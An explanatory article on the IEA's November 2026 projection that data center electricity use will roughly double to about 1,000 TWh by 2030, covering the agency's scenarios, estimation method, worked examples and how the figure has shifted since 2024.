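# The IEA's November 2026 projection that data center electricity use will double by 2030

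## The November 2026 report and the units it uses

On 19 November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) published the *World Energy Outlook 2026*, its annual study of the world's energy system. The report projects that data centers will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2030, roughly twice what they used in 2025. A data center is a building or campus of servers, storage and network equipment, with its cooling and power supply. Artificial intelligence (AI) accounts for much of the expected growth, because companies train and run AI models in data centers on large numbers of chips that use a lot of power.

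### The IEA and its Outlook

The IEA is an intergovernmental organization in Paris. Oil-importing countries founded it in 1974, after the 1973 oil shock, and it now covers all fuels and electricity. It has 32 member countries, including the United States, Japan and much of Europe, according to its April 2026 special report *Key Questions on Energy and AI*. China and India are "association countries", which have looser ties to the agency, although China is one of the world's largest data center markets. The IEA collects statistics and also advocates policies that it thinks will make energy more reliable, affordable and sustainable.

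The Outlook is the IEA's best-known publication. The agency calls it "the world's most authoritative source of global energy analysis and projections" on the event page for *World Energy Outlook 2026* (2026). Its analysts revise the whole study each year to reflect new data, market trends and government policies. Governments use it to see where their policies lead, energy companies and investors use it to judge future demand, and climate negotiators and campaigners also read it. The 2026 edition came out near the end of the UN climate talks in Antalya, Turkey.

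Data centers are a small part of the study. *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification* (Evans, 2026), an analysis for the climate publication Carbon Brief, does not list them among the main findings. The findings it lists include a possible peak in global carbon dioxide emissions in 2025, renewables becoming the largest energy source in the early 2040s, and energy demand for cooling overtaking demand for heating in 2026.

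### The energy shock of 2026

The Outlook appeared nine months into a war in the Middle East. The United States and Israel bombed Iran in February, and Iran began to blockade the Strait of Hormuz and attack tankers there. About a fifth of the world's oil shipments had passed through the strait before the crisis, and supply lines were still badly disrupted in November, according to AFP's report in Gulf Times, *Mideast crisis 'largest threat' to energy security ever* (2026). Fatih Birol, the IEA's executive director, wrote in his foreword that the crisis "dwarfs the scale of the oil shocks of the 1970s".

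Very little of the world's electricity comes from oil, so the blockade affects data centers mostly indirectly. One indirect effect is competition for power. Many governments have responded by trying to move cars, heating and industry from imported fuels to electricity, and 25 countries have announced new policies to do so since February, according to Xinhua's *Hormuz crisis reshapes global energy outlook, accelerates electrification* (2026). The new electric cars and heaters will need power stations and grid lines that data center developers also want.

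The IEA also modeled a case in which the crisis continues and the risks to shipping last. In that case, the need for oil flows through the strait falls from 20 million barrels a day before the war to 8.5 million in 2030. But the main scenarios changed little from the previous year's edition, as Evans notes, and the war probably did not produce the data center figure.

### Scenarios, projections and forecasts

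The 1,000 TWh figure comes from the Stated Policies Scenario, as Euronews' *Data centre energy consumption could double by 2030 straining grids, IEA warns* (2026) reported. A scenario describes how the energy system would develop under a fixed set of assumptions. The Outlook's three main scenarios differ mainly in what they assume about governments.

The IEA's Current Policies Scenario includes only measures that governments have already passed into law or brought into force. Evans points out that this effectively assumes governments everywhere drop their plans for anything further. The Stated Policies Scenario also includes policies that governments have firmly developed but not yet put into effect. It includes pledges only if firm policy backs them, and the IEA has to judge which policies are firm enough. For the Net Zero Emissions by 2050 scenario, the IEA starts from the target of limiting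 warming to 1.5 °C by 2100 and works backwards to what would have to happen.

Suppose a country has a law in force that makes data centers report their electricity use. Its energy ministry has also drafted and funded an efficiency standard that takes effect in 2028, and its prime minister has promised that all data centers will run on clean power by 2035. The Current Policies Scenario would include only the reporting law. The Stated Policies Scenario would include the law and very likely the standard, but not the promise.

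A result from any of these scenarios is a projection, which holds if its assumptions hold, whereas a forecast is a claim about what is most likely to happen. In a press release quoted in Headwaters Wire's *IEA says Hormuz crisis likely to leave lasting marks on energy sector* (2026), Birol said the Outlook contains several scenarios, "none of which are forecasts". The agency does publish forecasts of demand, supply and emissions through 2030 in its annual electricity market report, *Electricity 2026*, according to IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* (2026).

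Reporters often describe the IEA's scenario projections as forecasts. AFP's article in Gulf Times says the IEA "forecasts" a peak in oil demand, though the peak occurs in the middle scenario. A year earlier, the International Institute of Refrigeration's summary, *World Energy Outlook 2025*, said the agency "predicts" a 40% increase in peak electricity demand.

The difference between a forecast and a projection affects how to judge the number in 2030. If data centers turn out to use 1,300 TWh, a forecast of 1,000 TWh was wrong, but a projection of 1,000 TWh might still have been sound if governments had changed their policies in ways that raised demand. This defense is weaker for data centers than for coal, for example, because energy policy does not determine how many AI chips companies buy or how hard they run them, so the IEA has to make separate assumptions about that. The IEA's June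 2026 slides, *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), refer to "our central data centre demand outlook", and the agency explains the path of that outlook by bottlenecks in energy and technology supply. Readers who treat the projection as close to the agency's best estimate under present policies are therefore roughly right, even if the IEA declines to call it a forecast.

### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, and energy is the total amount it uses over a period. A 2-kilowatt kettle that runs for three minutes uses 0.1 kilowatt-hours, while a heater with the same power uses 48 kilowatt-hours if it runs for 24 hours.

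The convenient units for data centers are the gigawatt (GW), a million kilowatts or about the output of a large power station, and the terawatt-hour (TWh), a billion kilowatt-hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so a constant draw of one gigawatt uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 TWh, in a year. Dividing a yearly total in terawatt-hours by 8.76 gives the average draw in gigawatts.

The IEA estimated in its April 2026 report that data centers used 485 TWh in 2025, an average draw of about 55 GW. It projected 950 TWh for 2030, slightly below the November projection of 1,000 TWh, which is an average of about 114 GW. Meeting the increase to 1,000 TWh would take the equivalent of about 59 large power stations of 1 GW each, running without a break. In practice it would take more, because power stations stop for maintenance and the output of wind and solar plants depends on the weather.

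### Capacity, utilization and peak demand

A data center's capacity is the most power it is designed to draw, and its utilization is its average draw divided by that capacity. Average draw alone does not show how much capacity has been built. In 2024, data centers used around 415 TWh and their total capacity had almost reached 100 GW, as S&P Global reported from an April 2025 IEA study. As a rough estimate, their average draw was therefore about 47 GW, a little under half of capacity.

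That ratio probably understates how much of their capacity established sites use, because a data center that opened in December adds its full capacity to the total but almost nothing to the year's consumption. Even so, utilization stays below 100% because operators install spare equipment in case of failures, new halls take months to fill, and servers do not always run at full load.

Estimates of electricity use depend heavily on the assumed utilization rate. A campus with 1 GW of capacity uses about 4.1 TWh a year at 47% utilization and 7 TWh at 80%. Consumption of 1,000 TWh a year would take about 240 GW of data centers at 47% but only about 140 GW at 80%. Converting an announced number of gigawatts into yearly electricity use therefore requires a utilization rate.

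Peak demand is the highest power a grid's customers draw together at any moment in a year. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* gives Britain's peak as about 45 GW. Grid planners have to provide enough power stations and lines to meet that peak, even if demand is much lower for most of the year. A data center that draws a steady 1 GW adds 1 GW to the peak. Electric cars that use the same energy over the year might add almost nothing if their owners charge them at night. Peak demand is a better guide than yearly consumption to how much equipment a country has to build, though yearly consumption is more useful for estimating how much fuel it burns.

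### Conventional and AI-focused data centers

Conventional data centers store company records, serve websites and video, and run ordinary business software. Companies build AI-focused data centers mainly to train or run AI models. These centers use far more power in each rack, the cabinet that holds the servers, so they need heavier electrical equipment and stronger cooling. The IEA calls the newest large sites of this type "AI factories" and tracks them by satellite.

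*AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (Jones, 2026) reports that electricity demand from AI-focused data centers rose by 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for all data centers and 3% for electricity demand as a whole. The 17% includes the AI-focused sites, so demand from conventional data centers must have grown by less than that.

The IEA has also compared these sites to homes. A typical AI-focused data center consumes as much electricity as 100,000 households, and the largest ones under construction in 2025 would consume 20 times as much, according to NS Energy's *Energy and AI key findings from the IEA*. The comparison gives a sense of scale but is imprecise, because an average American household uses roughly three times as much electricity as a European one. An average draw of 100,000 homes could be about 120 megawatts (thousandths of a gigawatt) if they are American,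 or about 40 if they are European.

### The headline findings

The four findings about data centers from the November Outlook that received most of the attention measure different things. The 1,000 TWh is the energy that all data centers would use in one year. A second figure, about 50 GW, is the combined power of only the 93 AI factories that the IEA counts. *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), on the Chinese financial news site Eastmoney, gives the count as fewer than 100 large AI projects. The 140 data centers proposed in Britain could also require 50 GW, according to IET, but the two figures are unrelated.

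Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) puts the investment at about $4 trillion by 2030. Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026) and TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, from Turkey's state broadcaster, both report a 70% rise in emissions. Emissions would thus grow more slowly than electricity use, which roughly doubles.

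| Finding in the November 2026 Outlook | What it measures | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 TWh of electricity in 2030 | Energy used by all data centers in one year, in the Stated Policies Scenario | Euronews, 19 November 2026 |
| 93 AI factories with about 50 GW | Power, for the largest and newest AI sites only | IEA count; 50 GW in Eastmoney, 19 November 2026 |
| About $4 trillion of investment by 2030 | Money spent over several years | Asianet Newsable, November 2026 |
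| 70% higher carbon dioxide emissions by 2030 | Change in emissions from data centers | Kitson, 20 November 2026 |

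## How the IEA estimates data center electricity use

Nobody measures the total electricity use of the world's data centers, so the IEA estimates it from the equipment inside them. Its analysts estimate how many servers are running and how much power each one draws, then add the electricity used for cooling and other support. The 2025 figure of 485 TWh is therefore also an estimate, though better founded than any figure for 2030. The agency incorporates its data center results into the World Energy Outlook scenarios.

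### Why there is no measured total

Electricity companies meter large data centers but rarely publish how much a single customer uses. Smaller server rooms often share a meter with the offices or hospital around them. In its 2025 report *Energy and AI* (extract republished by REGlobal), the IEA warned of "substantial uncertainty" about data centers' current and future consumption.

Disclosures by the largest operators cover about a quarter of data center electricity use. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together used 110 TWh in 2024, out of about 416 TWh for all data centers, according to the IEA's April 2026 report. The 110 TWh is partly an estimate, because the IEA estimated Amazon's share from water figures. The IEA published its estimate for 2025 before any of the four companies' data for that year was available.

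Adding up the electricity used by each task that data centers perform would be no easier. Google reports that a typical text prompt to its Gemini model uses 0.24 watt-hours, and OpenAI gives 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query. The IEA assumed 1 watt-hour per query, to cover some heavier tasks, and multiplied that by 10 billion queries a day, roughly the number of internet searches worldwide. This gives about 3.6 TWh a year, less than 1% of what data centers use. Training, video generation and AI agents that work through long tasks must account for much more, but the companies have not said how they divide their capacity among these uses.

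### From shipments to electricity

The IEA's model starts from the number of servers shipped. This number is easier to get than direct measurements of electricity use, because a few manufacturers ship the servers and market research firms track the shipments closely. The model uses an approach that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center, has developed over the past two decades.

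The IEA's main data source is the research firm IDC, whose shipment figures and projections run from 2019 to 2028. The IEA checks them against other sources, including the research firms Omdia and SemiAnalysis. According to the IEA's *Data centre modelling approach presentation* (2025), the agency uses IDC's data for both the amount of equipment installed and how operators run it.

The IEA estimates the number of servers in use from shipments and how long servers last. If servers last five years, for example, the ones running at the end of 2030 are those shipped from 2026 to 2030. The IEA takes its lifetimes from American research. It estimates storage from shipments of hard drives, and network equipment from the number of ports on the servers.

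The next step is the power that each server draws. An idle server still uses electricity, and its use rises with the amount of work it does. The IEA represents this with a simple formula:

**average server power = idle power + (maximum power − idle power) × server load**

Server load, which the IEA calls the "utilisation rate", is the share of a server's computing resources in use. It differs from the utilization of a whole site. Maximum power is the most a server draws in operation, which can differ from its manufacturer's rating, especially for AI servers.

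The last step adds the overhead of the building. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data center's total electricity use divided by the electricity use of its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.4, every kilowatt-hour that reaches the equipment requires another 0.4 for cooling, power supply equipment and lighting. A perfect building would have a PUE of 1. The IEA sets a separate value for each type of data center and region, partly because hot climates require more cooling. The full calculation is then:

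**yearly electricity use = (servers + storage + network equipment) × PUE**

The analysts do this for each type of data center in each region and add up the results.

### A 100 MW example

An example site has 100 megawatts (MW) of installed capacity and a PUE of 1.25. Computing equipment accounts for 80 MW, made up of 7,500 AI servers rated at 10 kilowatts each and 5 MW of storage and network equipment that runs constantly. Each server draws at most 8 kilowatts in operation and 2 kilowatts when idle, and the average server load is 50%. These inputs are illustrative, but they give a utilization close to the IEA's average for large technology companies' sites.

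1. Each server draws 2 + (8 − 2) × 0.5 = 5 kilowatts on average.
2. The 7,500 servers draw 37.5 MW.
3. Storage and network equipment bring the total to 42.5 MW.
4. Multiplying by the PUE of 1.25 gives about 53 MW for the whole site.
5. Over 8,760 hours, the site uses about 0.47 TWh.

The site's utilization is therefore 53%, but its electricity use is sensitive to the inputs. If the server load rose from 50% to 80%, the site would use 0.61 TWh a year with the same servers. If the servers did no work, it would still draw 25 MW. If the same equipment ran at the original load in a building with a PUE of 1.89, the IEA's average for company-owned sites, the site would use 0.70 TWh a year.

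### What the count includes

The IEA counts three types of data center. Enterprise data centers, such as a bank's server rooms, belong to businesses or institutions that run them for their own use. At colocation and service provider sites, customers rent space for their own equipment or rent the equipment as well. Hyperscale data centers are the very large facilities of companies such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The estimates for each type come from the Base Case, the agency's central projection for data centers in April 2026.

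| Type | Installed capacity, 2025 | PUE, 2025 | Utilization, 2025 | Electricity use, 2025 | Electricity use, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale | 44 GW | 1.13 | 52% | 200 TWh | 378 TWh |
| Colocation and service provider | 41 GW | 1.49 | 47% | 170 TWh | 355 TWh |
| Enterprise | 29 GW | 1.89 | 45% | 115 TWh | 213 TWh |
| All data centers | 114 GW | 1.38 | 48% | 485 TWh | 945 TWh |

The IEA rounds the 945 TWh to 950 in its text. Computing equipment used 352 of the 485 TWh in 2025, and overhead used the other 133 TWh, more than a quarter of the total. Enterprise sites are the least efficient. They used 115 TWh to deliver 61 TWh to their equipment, while hyperscale sites used 200 TWh to deliver 177.

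Installed capacity in the table includes only equipment that is already in place, along with the cooling and power supply that support it. The IEA leaves out empty racks, so a half-full building with a design capacity of 200 MW might count as 100 MW. Utilization would be lower than 48% if the IEA measured it against design capacity, so applying 48% to the capacity a developer announces will tend to overstate a site's electricity use until the site is full.

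The count leaves out the networks that carry data between data centers and their users, such as fiber lines and mobile phone towers. It also leaves out phones and laptops, AI that runs on a chip inside a car or robot, and the factories that make the chips. Cryptocurrency mining isn't mentioned in the IEA's method notes, but it is probably excluded too, because miners mostly use specialized machines rather than ordinary servers. Studies that include mining or data networks will report higher figures for the same year, even if their data center estimates match the IEA's.

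### The estimate for 2025

Data center electricity use grew 17% in 2025, from 416 to 485 TWh. The IEA also describes this growth as "more than 15%" elsewhere in its April report and as "almost 20%" in its June slides. It was faster than the average of 12% a year over the five years to 2024, reported in The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025).

The projection for 2030 does not require growth to accelerate further. Consumption would have to rise about 14% a year to reach 945 TWh and a little under 16% a year to reach 1,000 TWh. Another five years of 17% annual growth would take it to about 1,060 TWh.

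IANS's *Data center electricity demand to grow nearly 26 pc globally in 2026* (2026) covers a different estimate, from a study that puts consumption at 447 TWh in 2025 and projects 565 TWh for 2026. The study's 2025 figure differs from the IEA's by 38 TWh, or about 8%, which is more than half of the growth that the IEA found for that year. Such a large gap for a year that has already ended suggests that any figure for 2030 is imprecise.

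### AI-focused sites

The IEA defines AI-focused data centers as those with large numbers of servers that contain accelerators, which are chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) that perform many calculations in parallel. Because the definition applies to whole sites, the electricity use of AI-focused data centers only approximates that of AI. Some AI models run in conventional data centers, and AI-focused sites also do some ordinary computing.

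In the Base Case, AI-focused data centers use around 465 TWh in 2030. The IEA calls this a tripling in its summary and an increase of "more than threefold" in the body of the report. If the increase is more than threefold, they used less than 155 TWh in 2025, or under a third of the total for all data centers. The IEA's detailed tables break down consumption by owner type and region but don't list AI separately, so readers cannot check the 2025 figure directly.

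The figure of 155 TWh for AI-focused sites in 2025 can be checked against that year's growth rates. If these sites used 155 TWh after growing by 50%, they used about 103 TWh in 2024 and added 52 TWh. Conventional sites must then have added the remaining 17 TWh of the year's growth, an increase of between 5% and 6%. Those numbers are plausible, and they mean that AI-focused sites already accounted for about three quarters of the growth in 2025.

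The 465 TWh is also consistent with the server shipments the IEA expects. It equals an average draw of 53 GW. AI-focused sites would need roughly 86 GW of computing equipment to draw that much at 48% utilization and the average PUE of 1.29 that the IEA projects for 2030. In the Base Case, shipments of AI servers reach about 20 GW a year by 2030, so a little over four years of shipments at that rate would be enough. Shipments will be smaller before 2030, but some servers from 2025 and earlier should still be running.

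### The three-quarters share

Press reports on the November Outlook differ on one figure. Asianet Newsable says that AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase in data centers' electricity use, while other reports apply the same share to investment. The two claims are easy to confuse but different, because AI servers cost far more than conventional ones and could make up three quarters of spending without making up three quarters of the added electricity.

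The press claim that AI-focused sites account for three quarters of the growth in data center electricity use is believable but slightly high, judging by the IEA's April figures. In the Base Case, these sites' use grows from at most 155 TWh to 465 TWh, an increase of at least 310 TWh, while use by all data centers grows by 460 TWh. AI-focused sites therefore account for at least 67% of the growth, or 71% if they used 140 TWh in 2025, so "about two thirds or more" is a safer description than three quarters.

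The November projection has data center electricity use rising from 485 to 1,000 TWh, an increase of 515 TWh. If AI-focused sites account for three quarters of that, their use would grow by about 386 TWh. How many times over their use would multiply is sensitive to the starting level. If it exactly tripled, the increase would be twice the starting level, so these sites would have used about 193 TWh in 2025, at least 38 TWh above the maximum implied by the April report. If they instead started from 155 TWh, they would use 541 TWh in 2030, 3.5 times as much as in 2025.

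An increase of three and a half times is consistent with "more than threefold", so "tripling" is most likely a loose description. The 515 TWh is also approximate, because it is the difference between a November projection and an April estimate. Kitson reports only that the 1,000 TWh is double the current level, which would put consumption today nearer 500 TWh.

### Which inputs are solid and which are guesses

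The IEA's inputs are most certain for the next two years, because buyers order AI chips well in advance and satellite images show the largest sites under construction. Component supply also limits growth. AI chips need a special type of fast memory, and analysts the IEA cites estimate that current production can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. A new memory factory takes about two years to start operating, so more investment could not raise that limit much before 2028.

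PUE is also fairly predictable. It depends largely on a building's cooling system and location, which are expensive to change later. The best hyperscale sites already achieve 1.1 to 1.2, so they have little room to improve. The IEA expects the average for all data centers to fall from 1.38 to 1.29 by 2030 as efficient new sites outnumber old ones. If the average did not fall at all, data centers with the same computing equipment would use about 1,010 TWh in 2030 instead of 945, a difference of about 7%.

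Shipments at the end of the decade are much less certain. If servers last five years, almost none of those that will be running at the end of 2030 existed in 2025, and IDC's projections stop in 2028. For later years the IEA relies on newer industry projections from Omdia, in which annual accelerator shipments grow by a factor of 2.2 between 2025 and 2030. These projections depend on how much customers will pay for AI, which is hard to predict from chip orders placed in 2026.

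Estimating electricity use from a count of chips also requires knowing how much power each chip draws. The power density of AI servers increased elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA expects it to increase another fourfold by 2027. An error in the expected power draw of 2029 hardware would directly cause an error in the total.

Utilization may be the weakest input, because operators seldom disclose it. The IEA bases server loads and idle power largely on American estimates and applies them worldwide, although the United States has less than half of installed capacity. Average utilization stays at about 48% from 2025 to 2030. The Base Case has 226 GW of installed capacity in 2030, so each percentage point of utilization adds about 20 TWh that year. A rise of less than three points would increase the projection from April's 945 TWh to November's 1,000 TWh with no additional equipment.

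Server utilization could rise or fall. AI agents can work through the night without a person waiting for an answer, which would keep servers busier. But companies that buy chips before they need them, for fear of missing out on scarce supply, could leave more of them idle.

The projection for enterprise data centers is a less obvious source of doubt. The IEA projects that their annual electricity use will grow by 98 TWh between 2025 and 2030, more than a fifth of the total increase. It grew by only 15 TWh in the two years to 2025, so yearly growth would have to rise from about 7 TWh to about 20 TWh. That could happen if many companies buy their own AI servers. If they rent computing from cloud providers instead, the same work would run in data centers with much less energy overhead, and total electricity use would be lower.

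The world total is probably more reliable than the figures for individual countries. Global shipments limit how many servers can exist, but the IEA has to infer where many of them went. It starts from IDC's regional breakdown and refines it with project lists, market revenue data and a 2016 World Bank index of digital adoption. An error in this step would assign consumption to the wrong country but change the total only slightly, because cooling needs differ between countries.

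## How the IEA's projection has changed since 2024

The IEA's central projection for data center electricity use in 2030 has changed very little since April 2025. Readers often compare five figures for future use that the agency has published since January 2024, which include 1,000 TWh both as a possible total for 2026 and as the projection for 2030. Most of the differences between the five come from what the IEA counted, which year it started from and how it rounded.

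The oldest figure is in *Electricity 2024*, the agency's electricity market report. It is a range for 2026 and includes electricity used to process transactions in cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin. The four later figures are all for 2030.

| Publication | Starting point | Projection | What it covers | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Electricity 2024*, January 2024 | 460 TWh in 2022 | 620 to 1,050 TWh in 2026 | Data centers and cryptocurrency | Range around a base case of just over 800 TWh |
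| *Energy and AI*, April 2025 | 415 TWh in 2024 | 945 TWh in 2030 | Data centers | Base Case |
| *World Energy Outlook 2025*, November 2025 | Level at the time | Double by 2030 | Data centers | Outlook scenarios |
| *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, April 2026 | 485 TWh in 2025 | 950 TWh in 2030 | Data centers | Base Case |
| *World Energy Outlook 2026*, November 2026 | Level at the time | About 1,000 TWh in 2030 | Data centers | Stated Policies Scenario |

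### The 2024 range for 2026

Cryptocurrency made up about 110 of the 460 TWh in 2022, and the IEA expected it to reach about 160 TWh in 2026. Data centers alone therefore used about 350 TWh in 2022 and would use about 640 TWh in 2026 in the base case. The 350 TWh fits the agency's later estimates, which start at 360 TWh for 2023, and this is further evidence that the later estimates exclude cryptocurrency.

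The summary of *Electricity 2024* said that consumption could exceed 1,000 TWh in 2026, roughly as much as Japan uses. A year later the IEA used the same comparison for 2030, calling 945 TWh slightly more than Japan's total consumption, as The Star reported. The first number was close to the top of the IEA's range and included cryptocurrency, while the second was a central estimate for data centers alone, so the two headlines do not mean that the IEA postponed its projection by four years.

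The total for 2026 is not yet known. Data centers will use about 550 TWh if their consumption grows by 14%, the average annual rate needed to reach 945 TWh in 2030, and a little under 570 TWh if it grows by 17%, as it did in 2025. The study that IANS covered projects 565 TWh for 2026, although it starts from a lower figure for 2025. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* forecasts that total electricity demand will grow by 3.6% in 2026, up from 3% in 2025, and lists new data centers among the causes.

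Adding 110 to 160 TWh for cryptocurrency gives a total of roughly 660 to 730 TWh. The 2024 range includes this total, but only because the range was so wide. The likely result is in the lower part of the range, about 10% to 20% below the base case. To reach the top, data centers alone would have to use about 890 TWh in 2026, 84% more than in 2025. Their average draw would have to rise by 46 GW in one year, but memory manufacturers could supply parts for only about 25 GW of AI servers a year.

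The base case seems to have overestimated electricity use by conventional data centers rather than by AI. *Electricity 2024* estimated that the AI servers shipped in 2023 by Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, used about 7 TWh a year, and projected that AI's consumption would grow at least tenfold by 2026. That suggests 70 TWh or somewhat more for AI, which leaves around 550 TWh for conventional sites. In 2025, conventional sites used roughly 330 to 345 TWh and AI-focused sites used about 140 to 155 TWh. The older AI figure counts servers and the newer one counts whole sites, but the gap for conventional data centers is too large for this difference to explain fully.

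Later in 2024 the IEA raised its projection of total global electricity demand by 2,200 TWh, or 6%. Latitude Media reported that data centers contributed to the increase but were not the main reason for it. The IEA published its first global study of data centers based on its own models, *Energy and AI*, in April 2025.

### From April 2025 to April 2026

The central projection for 2030 was 945 TWh in both April reports, but the second report rounded it to 950 TWh.

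The projected growth looks smaller because the base year changed from 2024 to 2025. The 2030 projection is still 945 TWh, which is 2.3 times the 2024 level but slightly less than twice the 2025 level, so "more than double" became "roughly double". Part of the projected growth had already happened by 2025. Growth at a constant annual rate from 415 TWh in 2024 to 945 TWh in 2030 would put use at about 476 TWh in 2025, and the IEA's estimate for that year was 485 TWh. The agency describes the growth in 2025 as "in line with IEA projections".

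The total stayed the same despite a year of new data on chips, prices and projects, which is a little surprising. The IEA updated its inputs, including the industry projections of server shipments, and new inputs would normally change a model's result at least slightly. The agency presents its decision as a judgment on "the balance of evidence". It probably decided that the new information did not justify a different central case, rather than accepting whatever total the model produced.

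In April 2026, the IEA lowered its highest case for data center electricity use in 2030 to 1,008 TWh. A year earlier, that case had consumption tripling from its 2024 level to about 1,250 TWh. The agency had become more confident that supply problems would prevent very fast growth before 2030.

The International Institute of Refrigeration (IIR) summarized the finding of the *World Energy Outlook 2025*, which came out between the two April reports, as a doubling by 2030. This summary is too imprecise to show whether the IEA had changed its projection, because doubling the 2024 level gives about 830 TWh and doubling the 2025 level gives 970 TWh.

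The IIR also says in its summary that demand will double "only in the United States, China and the EU". This probably garbles a point about where most of the growth will occur. In the IEA's regional figures from April 2026, the United States, China and Europe account for 88% of the growth to 2030. Consumption in Africa and the Middle East still grows by about 80%, faster than in Europe, though from a very low level.

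### Whether the November figure is an increase

The November figure of about 1,000 TWh is about 55 TWh, or 6%, higher than the 945 TWh in April's tables. The IEA does not appear to have explained the difference publicly. The change of scenario probably explains little of it, because the Outlook's scenarios incorporate the agency's data center results, so both figures should come from the same model.

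Euronews gives the number as "roughly 1,000", which could mean a figure such as 960 or 1,030. The figure 945 to the nearest hundred is 900, but someone who started from the rounded figure of 950 could reach 1,000.

Other numbers from the two reports give mixed evidence on whether the projection changed. In April the IEA said that its projection implied $3.9 trillion of investment in data centers between 2026 and 2030, and the November figure was about $4 trillion. If the IEA had raised the projected growth in electricity use from 460 to 515 TWh by adding more data centers, investment should have risen by about 12%, to almost $4.4 trillion. The small change in investment suggests that the projection is nearly unchanged.

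AI's share of the growth, however, suggests a genuine increase. Asianet Newsable reported in November that the share was three quarters, slightly above the 67% to 71% implied by April's figures. Adding 55 TWh to AI-focused sites and nothing to conventional ones would raise the share to between 71% and 74%. The higher share would also fit a small rise in assumed utilization, which needs no extra investment.

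It seems most likely that the IEA revised its 2030 projection slightly upward from 945 TWh, and that the IEA or the press then rounded it up to 1,000 TWh. The difference is not good evidence that growth has accelerated. At the projected growth rate, data centers' electricity use would rise from 945 to 1,000 TWh in about five months. The difference is also about 6%, which is smaller than the 8% gap between the IEA's estimate for 2025 and the one that IANS reported.

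### Why the total moved so little

The stability of the projection seems surprising at first, because the AI industry grew quickly. Capital expenditure by five large technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025 and was due to rise by another 75% in 2026, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The main providers of AI models reported three times as many active users and five times as much revenue as a year earlier, and the capacity of AI factories more than tripled in 18 months. To encourage construction, at least 37 American states had tax incentives for data centers by late 2025, and India added new ones in its 2026 budget.

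The IEA acknowledges that booming investment and longer lists of planned projects "would appear to point to an upward revision". It kept its central case because it thinks "real financial and physical frictions" will limit growth in the next few years.

Part of the answer is that the projection already assumed investment of $3.9 trillion over five years, an average of $780 billion a year. The largest cloud companies and their newer rivals have announced $715 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, slightly less than that average. The two figures do not cover exactly the same spending, since some of the companies' money goes to other things and many other firms also build data centers. Even so, spending on this scale is roughly what reaching 945 TWh would require, so a sharp rise from 2025 to 2026 does not by itself imply that consumption will exceed the projection.

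Supply limits are the IEA's main explanation. Companies can order more AI servers than manufacturers can make, and the limit set by memory production is broadly in line with the additions in the Base Case. Orders beyond that limit mostly lengthen waiting times and raise prices. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while manufacturers' stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. Some of the increase in spending must therefore have paid for more expensive parts rather than more computers. Data centers that get servers may still have to wait for transformers, gas turbines or a grid connection.

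Financing could also limit data center construction. Technology companies used to pay for most of their data centers with income from their existing businesses, but their planned spending for 2026 would use almost all of that cash, so they have begun to borrow heavily. Investors became more cautious in late 2025, and the share prices of the large cloud companies and chip designers stopped rising. The IEA treats this as a reason not to assume that announced spending will keep growing at the same pace.

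Efficiency explains how AI use could grow so much faster than electricity use. Google reported that the energy needed for a typical Gemini text prompt fell by a factor of 33 in 12 months, a result that the *World Energy Outlook 2025* cites. Most of the recent gains have come from software, such as smaller models and better ways of grouping requests. Hardware improves more slowly, but leading AI chips have still performed 30% to 40% more calculations per unit of electricity each year. If that continued, a new chip in 2030 could do roughly four to five times as much work as a new chip in 2025 with the same electricity.

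Newer uses of AI have offset some of these savings. In an IEA comparison based on open models, the chips running a medium-sized model used about 0.05 watt-hours to generate a piece of text. An AI agent that reasoned step by step through a multi-stage task needed about 50 watt-hours, a thousand times as much. The agent figure is only a rough estimate, but a gap this large makes the number of users or queries a poor guide to electricity use. A company could halve the energy it uses for each piece of text and still use more electricity overall if its customers switched to agents.

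Efficiency affects the projected total less than one might expect from these numbers, because the IEA bases its projection on servers rather than queries. When an AI model becomes more efficient, the same servers can handle more requests. The total in 2030 falls only if companies then buy fewer servers or use them less. Lower costs may instead attract so many new users that companies buy more. The limited supply of servers therefore better explains why the total hasn't changed, while efficiency explains how the number of users could triple in the meantime.

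The supply argument is strongest for the years up to 2027. The IEA expects the memory shortage to last at least until late that year, but factories that companies started building in 2026 could be producing by 2028. If manufacturers shipped an extra 5 GW of AI servers each year from 2028 to 2030, those servers would add almost 70 TWh to consumption in 2030 at the Base Case's utilization and overheads. That is more than the difference between the April and November figures. The agency expects most of the possible "longer-term upside" to come after 2030, but some could come earlier.

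### The projection for 2035

The IEA's April 2026 report projects that data centers will use 1,193 TWh of electricity in 2035 in the Base Case. *Energy and AI* gave about 1,200 TWh a year earlier, so this projection has not changed either. Press coverage of the November Outlook focused on 2030, and the April figure remains the most useful guide to what the agency expects in the following five years. The IEA calls its 2035 figures "exploratory" because it has industry projections of server shipments for only about five years ahead.

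In the Base Case, growth slows abruptly after 2030. Consumption rises by about 14% a year from 2025 to 2030 and by less than 5% a year from 2030 to 2035. Data centers add an average of 92 TWh a year in the first period and 50 TWh a year in the second, which is less than the 69 TWh they added in 2025.

Some slowdown would follow if server shipments stopped growing. Servers last only a few years. While the number in use is growing quickly, most new servers add to the total, but later many replace old ones. If servers lasted five years and manufacturers shipped 20 GW of AI servers every year, the total in use would level off at 100 GW. The slowdown in the Base Case therefore largely reflects an assumption that sales of AI servers will stop rising quickly around 2030.

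More efficient buildings also hold the total down. Computing equipment uses 35% more electricity in 2035 than in 2030, but total consumption rises by only 26% because average power usage effectiveness improves from 1.29 to 1.21. Without that improvement, the 2035 total would be about 1,270 TWh.

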